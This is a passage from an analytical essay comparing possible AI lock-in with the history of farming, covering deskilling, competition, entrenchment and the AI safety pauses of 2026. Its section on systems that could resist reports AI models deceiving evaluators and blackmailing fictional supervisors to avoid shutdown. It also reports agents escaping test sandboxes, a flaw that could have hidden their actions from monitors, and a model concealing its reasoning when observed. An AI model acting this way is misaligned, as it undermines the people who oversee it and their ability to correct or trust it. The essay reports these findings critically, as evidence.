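A society could also lose the skills it needs to work without AI. The best-known evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

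The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the difference.

Loss of skill is one possible explanation. But this was an observational study, and the patients or the working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out many more examinations after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They also found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than before AI arrived. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that as well as lost skill could. Even if the doctors lost some skill, the study could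 not show whether they would regain it after a few months without AI.

People may also stop learning skills before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers expect AI to take over a task and stop paying for training in it. Fewer people can then do the task, which gives everyone more reason to use AI. A student who avoids a profession because they expect AI to take it over may be acting sensibly, but if most students do the same, too few trained people will be left to check the AI's work or take over from it.

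Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, offers a theory of how careful users could also stop checking an AI's answers. Some people question the answers or check them against other sources, while others simply accept them. Users change their habits according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Someone who mainly wants to produce a lot may stop checking and so miss the errors that would have made them resume. Once most people work this way, careful users look slow by comparison and come under pressure to stop checking too. Hila calls this "delegation lock-in".

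Hila treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if they all checked, because they could then rely on each other's work. But each person saves time by skipping the checking, whatever the others do, so they all have reason to skip it.

Hila adapts Arthur's formula to include this decline in quality. If *n* people use AI, its value to each of them is

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

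where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they cost, and *r* is how much each user gains from another person working the same way. In Arthur's model, a technology only becomes more attractive as more people use it. In Hila's, quality eventually falls, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

An example with invented numbers shows why people might continue anyway. Suppose a report written by hand has a quality of 10 and takes four hours, or 2.5 units of quality per hour, while a report written with AI has a quality of 8 and takes one hour. A worker who cares only about quality per hour will keep using AI until the quality of the AI reports falls below 2.5, even without any benefit from doing what others do. If the worker gets out of practice and can manage only a quality of 6 by hand in the same four hours, writing by hand gives 1.5 units per hour,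 and the AI reports would have to fall below 1.5 before it made sense to switch back. Lost skill can therefore delay a return without making it impossible.

Hila has no data to show that people behave like this, and the formula does not give the rate at which quality falls. The theory also allows for better outcomes. Enough people may keep checking their work because they care about accuracy or understanding, and colleagues may agree on rules about when to use AI. Employers and governments could require people to record their sources and submit to audits, so that they benefit from working carefully. Hila thinks delegation lock-in could also break down if undetected errors became common enough.

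In this argument, lock-in lasts as long as it takes people to relearn what they have forgotten. If there are still teachers, records and places to practise, a country could probably train doctors to work without AI again within some years, though patients would suffer in the meantime. The danger is greater where nobody alive has done the work, or where hospitals, power grids and food supplies would fail before people had time to learn. Giving up AI would then be more like giving up electricity. The Polish study is evidence of a much smaller effect, in one skill over a few months.

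### Deliberate entrenchment

The strongest claims concern people who try to make their decisions permanent. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to record a complicated set of goals exactly and build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI usually means AI that can do almost all the work people do, at least as well or as cheaply.

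Rulers have often wanted their laws to last for ever, but their successors disagreed with them, rivals overthrew them, or later generations read the laws differently. Assadi explains how AGI could remove some of these causes of change. Writing loses part of what its author meant, whereas AI systems could store far more detail and use error-correcting codes to keep it intact. They would not grow old and could copy themselves. If one began to drift from its goals, the others could restore an earlier version. An AI that enforced the law could also answer questions about cases its makers never considered, which a written constitution cannot do.

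Even an institution that kept its goals perfectly could lose a war, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. With no serious rival on Earth, it would face few threats apart from natural disasters and perhaps other civilisations. The argument also assumes that somebody can build an AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers choose. If nobody can, the future might still be fixed, but by goals nobody intended.

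The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events in the coming decades could affect how well the future goes for an extremely long time, even if they do not settle every detail of it. Besides institutions run by AGI, he discusses rulers who use technology to avoid dying, people who design their successors to share their values, and space settlements that are easy to defend. Each would remove something that has kept past decisions from lasting, such as the death of the people who made them.

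Some of the conditions for entrenchment don't require AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote in 2019 that widespread surveillance was already possible for a government that could pay for it, and that it might permanently make authoritarian governments better at suppressing dissent. They added that whether this happened would depend more on politics than on technology. The conflict Jedlička expects could allow opponents to stop a government from entrenching itself, but he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power and might settle a society's path permanently.

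The argument is weaker on how the world would get from many rival powers to a single dominant institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly ask whether such an institution could last, so their conclusion can be right even if nobody ever creates one. Countries that distrust each other would have strong reasons to keep their armies, and one that tried to impose its goals would have to defeat the rest. More limited forms of lock-in are easier to imagine. For example, a single government could use AI to stay in power for a century or two, until a stronger foreign country or a failure in its own systems ended its rule.

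Complete entrenchment would be much harder to reverse than a bad technical standard or a forgotten skill. Even if everybody wanted to go back, they could fail, because the institution's purpose would be to stop them. Entrenchment does not require people to depend on AI for food or work, or to lose any ability except the ability to overthrow their rulers.

Entrenchment also conflicts with the competition argument, in which nobody controls the outcome. If competitors remained, none of them could be sure of keeping its goals, because rivals with more useful goals might displace it. A world government strong enough to stop harmful competition would have much of the power needed to make its own goals permanent. Assadi regards AGI as a way for humanity to choose its future, but a small group might make that choice at a single moment. Assadi also warns that trying to prevent a future shaped by competition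 could create serious risks.

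## What the farming record can and cannot say about AI

Competition is the argument for AI lock-in with the closest parallel in the history of farming. People who combined foraging with a few crops could live that way for thousands of years, but denser farming populations eventually took over most of their land. This could happen even if every village was free to stop farming. The Moriori lived from the sea for three centuries after their ancestors gave up farming, then lost their islands to people who grew potatoes.

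The outcome depended on the size of the farmers' advantage. Foragers in the north-east Baltic and hunters on the Great Plains held their own against herders and farmers, and the Māori who conquered the Chathams won with muskets rather than numbers. So the record supports the claim that people who decline a technology lose out when its users gain enough to overpower or outgrow them. We cannot learn from archaeology whether AI gives companies or countries that much of an advantage.

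Competition over AI would also work much faster. Lenton and Scheffer point out that one way of life can displace others by outlasting them or by spreading faster. They estimate that outlasting takes about 500 years, which may fit early societies but is far too slow to explain the Industrial Revolution. Farmers spread largely by having more children, which takes generations. In AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers charity, every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. A company that loses this contest can close, and its staff can find work with the winner. People can't leave a country that falls behind as easily, so the comparison with farming is more worrying for countries than for companies.

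As with farming, people become locked in to AI once they can no longer produce what they need without it. In the invented valley, this happened when crops supplied only a third of the food, so the share of work people do with AI may also be a poor guide to whether they could stop using it.

Another invented example shows how the threshold could work without any population growth. A city's hospitals must see 1,000 patients a day. They have 100 doctors, and each can see 12 patients a day without AI or 20 with it. The hospitals could give up AI and still see 1,200 patients. But suppose they save money by letting the staff shrink to 50, which is enough with AI. If they then gave it up, they could see only 600 patients, leaving 400 untreated. To be able to give up AI and still see everyone, they would need at least 84 doctors, because 83 could see only 996 patients.

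The hospitals could get back above the limit by training more doctors, which would take years. A village that had outgrown its wild food could not go back until some of its people left or died. The hospitals could also calculate the limit in advance and decide to keep 84 doctors, whereas early farmers could not have known how many people their valley could feed without crops. Dependence on AI would therefore be easier to foresee and undo than dependence on wheat, as long as somebody kept count and paid for the extra doctors.

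Increasing returns fit the farming record poorly. They should make a technology with a long lead hard to dislodge, yet farmers in the eastern woodlands of North America eventually dropped goosefoot, and people in Britain largely gave up cereals. A crop becomes only slightly more useful when other people grow it. Neighbours can supply seed and advice, but a family can eat its own barley even if no one else grows any.

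AI may fit Arthur's model better, but a company that replaced one kind of AI with another would still depend on AI, just as Woodland farmers who changed crops still depended on their fields.

Deliberate entrenchment has no real parallel in farming. Nobody in the Neolithic planned to make agriculture permanent, and nobody had the means. The closest parallel comes from recent centuries, when American officials told the Cheyenne to farm on reservations and missionaries settled Amazonian foragers in villages. These outsiders imposed their way of life on people they had overpowered, but they could not hold their own successors to a plan for thousands of years. The history of farming can't show whether AI would make that possible.

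### Years instead of centuries

Wheat and barley took about 3,000 years to change fully under cultivation, while ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into general use, was four years old in November 2026. Faster change makes lock-in more likely in one way, because people have less time to notice that they are losing the ability to stop. The invented valley, growing as slowly as early farming populations did, had about 900 years to turn back, while the hospitals would pass their limit in the fourth year if they lost five doctors a year.

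*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, warns that the pace of AI development could increase further. It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

But speed also removes one reason Harari gives for why farmers did not turn back, that nobody remembered living differently. Nearly everyone who now uses AI at work has done the same work without it. A fast change is also easier to see. Each generation of early farmers lived much as their parents had, so there was little to oppose. Some people already oppose AI, and Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage it by corrupting its training data.

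### A few developers and one market

People domesticated plants independently in at least ten parts of the world, and thousands of communities decided for themselves how far to adopt them. If one community gave up farming, others continued, and any harm farming did to a community stayed local. AI development is far more concentrated. Jedlička describes a field controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of others, with support from banks, investors and government agencies, while the Chinese state puts vast resources into its own research.

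The concentration of AI development makes an agreement to stop easier to imagine. A few companies and two governments could negotiate one, whereas nobody could have negotiated with every village in the Fertile Crescent. Concentration also makes any shared mistake much larger, because there are few separate trials to compare and few places where people are doing something else. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is exaggerated and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control" of AI, according to *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) from TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster. On his view, an agreement among a few companies could itself be a step towards lock-in.

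The concentration may not last if, as Jedlička expects, different regions develop AI separately. This would restore some of the variety early farming had, but more independent developers would also make an agreement harder to reach.

### Somewhere to go and somebody to learn from

Most peoples who gave up farming had open grassland, forest or unhunted shores to move to. They often also had neighbours who had kept their hunting and gathering skills, such as the mobile hunters of the Plains, and others who still farmed and would trade their crops.

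Someone who wants to avoid AI needs an employer, a bank and a hospital that work without it, rather than land. If competition pushes all employers, banks and hospitals to adopt AI, there may be no alternative left. If people everywhere stop practising a skill at about the same time, no neighbours will be left to teach it. Both differences would make AI harder to leave than early farming was.

They matter less if adoption is uneven. Lenton and Scheffer note that industrial capitalism still coexists with farming societies and a little foraging, so even very successful ways of life have not replaced all others. Rules could also protect places where people work without AI. A hospital that kept a few wards free of AI would preserve skills, as the Plains hunters did. But foragers kept hunting because it fed them, whereas somebody would have to pay for the wards.

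### Systems that could resist

Harari's description of wheat manipulating people was figurative, but an AI system might really try to stop people from switching it off. TVW mentions reports that AI models in controlled simulations tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tested whether its AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, could break out of their closed test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research,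 two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

This is evidence that AI agents have some of the skills they would need to resist, but OpenAI had given them the task of escaping. The company said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, and it was able to stop its training runs when it chose to. The simulations were fictional, so they are weak evidence of what a system would do if someone really tried to retire it.

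Better tests may be hard to design. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. If these findings are right, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

People could also resist on AI's behalf. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers, suppliers and owners whose income depends on the industry's growth. Early farmers also had a stake in their fields and stores, but that did not give one village influence over every other village.

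### Records and rules

Written records, like Buffalo Bird Woman's account of Hidatsa gardening, make it easier to relearn an old skill. Early farmers had only memory. A hospital can keep manuals, recordings and the histories of past patients, which would help it retrain doctors faster. Records do not replace practice, and they can't bring back a lost crop such as the woodland farmers' goosefoot.

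Records also keep a technology from disappearing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as an example of lock-in, because people now know how to make them and cannot return to earlier forms of warfare. A community in Neolithic Britain that stopped sowing wheat could forget the crop, but a society that gave up advanced AI would still have the knowledge to rebuild it and would have to keep people from doing so. Copies of published models would also remain on private computers.

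Early farmers had no laws with which to limit farming. No authority covered more than a small part of the Fertile Crescent, so even if people had known where farming was leading, they could not have agreed to limit it. Governments can regulate AI and sign treaties. Dave Karpf, who studies how technology companies present themselves, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others (Karpf, 2026). The ability to regulate is probably the most important difference from early farming that counts against lock-in, but it counts for much less if governments choose not to use it. TVW reports that President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and has preferred a voluntary arrangement for testing new models to an industry-wide mandate.

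### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed some of their own work several times in 2026, which offers a small test of whether competition makes stopping impossible. But in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. 80,000 Hours describes a similar clause in OpenAI's safety rules, which since 2025 have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

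In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which is a narrower request than the call to slow down described in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories thought that society might need "the option to buy time" and worried that the option did not yet exist.

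OpenAI paused twice within weeks of the letter. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause on its biggest training run lasted a few weeks. 80,000 Hours says that outside testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

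The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, cut their internet access and checked for other ways they could get online. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. Late in September the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its model "for your hardest projects".

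Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their behaviour fits human values, and was not responding to a particular incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei presents these steps as experiments,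 not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

So companies can stop for a while, even on their own. The competitive effect is less clear. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. But Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. Karpf had also said in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and a leader can delay for six weeks more easily than a company trying to catch up. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that it saw this the same way.

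### Pausing a model and giving up a technology

The Cheyenne stopped planting, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed their next model while people went on using the existing ones. Rojas notes that Anthropic's delay does not affect the models already on sale. A closer comparison is a village that puts off clearing a new field but keeps harvesting its old ones.

The questions for sorting prehistoric cases make the difference clearer. The companies chose to give up some training, testing and releases for between 11 days and a couple of months, though under pressure from incidents. Where they have already resumed, they made that decision themselves. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether society could do without AI. They are better evidence about whether companies could avoid building more powerful AI. The two questions are separate because a society could freeze AI at its present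 level and still depend on it completely.

80,000 Hours makes the same distinction to reassure its audience. It says companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the present ones, though many people imagine that slowing down AI means "pulling the plug on ChatGPT". People would therefore lose much less from a halt in development than from giving up AI. But because they could keep using the present models, a halt would not preserve doctors' skills or keep the hospitals above their limit of 84.

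Both companies now want rules that would let everyone slow down together. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

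Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares OpenAI's plan with Amodei's, neither of which would halt development. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between companies and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

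OpenAI's plan leaves the competition problem mostly unsolved, because a company that slows down can't be sure its rivals are doing the same. Amodei's plan would address it within one country, if its legislature passed the law. Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the companies' commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but says they have not fully delivered it.

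In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects it to bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone.

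If Amodei would welcome a pause but thinks his rivals make it impossible, he is describing the kind of trap that Alexander and Assadi fear. If he would reject a pause regardless, he is more like the Mandan, who could have lived on bison but kept planting. The difference between being unable to stop and not wanting to matters for judging lock-in, but it is hard to see from outside.

### Which part of the history to cite

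Writers on AI who use farming as a precedent have mostly focused on its outcome. Karnofsky used the agricultural revolution as a measure of how large a change AI might cause, and his definition of transformative AI does not mention whether that change could be undone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone added irreversibility, but they judge it only after a change has finished. Farming then counts as irreversible almost automatically, since it now feeds nearly everyone. Their test cannot be applied to 8500 BC, when the change was still under way and many cultivators could have stopped.

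Their description of the agricultural revolution as a transition from hunting and gathering to large, settled civilisations has a similar effect, because it leaves out the millennia between the first sowing and the first cities. Their chart of human progress, which shows world output and the capacity to make war, starts in 2000 BC, some 7,500 years after people in southwestern Asia probably began to sow. This does not matter much for their main purpose, comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, but a reader could easily think that the adoption of farming was a single event.

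Alexander and Assadi also treat farming as a warning, but they base their argument on how farming spread rather than on how the first farmers lived. Most of the evidence for reversals doesn't undermine this argument because it concerns small groups. Cases where farmers lacked an advantage, such as the Plains, are a bigger problem for it.

Someone who thinks AI could be undone might cite farming's long experimental phase. Graeber and Wengrow collected much of the evidence for that phase, but they used it to argue about hierarchy. Jedlička argues that AI futures may branch or reverse, but his cases, such as the printing press and the power loom, come from much later periods. He also warns that these cases are only ways of noticing patterns and don't imply that AI will repeat any of them.

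Lenton and Scheffer draw a different lesson from the same history, though about the environment rather than AI. They think people can escape harmful systems that have become locked in by building alternatives that spread faster and last longer. Maize displaced goosefoot in roughly this way. By analogy, a safer kind of AI might displace a dangerous one if it were also more useful, but people would still depend on AI just as much.

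Anyone who cites farming's long experimental phase as evidence that people could give up AI has to show that they will keep a workable alternative for a long time, as cultivators in the Fertile Crescent kept their wild wheat. To argue from the later history that AI will be permanent, one has to show that something will hold people to it as firmly as population growth held them to farming. The hospital example suggests that lost skills could hold people to AI for some years, but it gives no reason to think they would do so permanently. Either comparison can make its conclusion look obvious because it assumes the point that needs proving.

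The choice could also affect what happens. Jedlička draws on the sociological idea that people act on what they believe about a situation, so a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. If hospital managers believe that nobody can ever do without AI, they have no reason to pay for 84 doctors when 50 will do, and employing fewer doctors helps make the belief true. Managers who expect to have thousands of years to change their minds, because early farmers did, might let the staff shrink just as readily.
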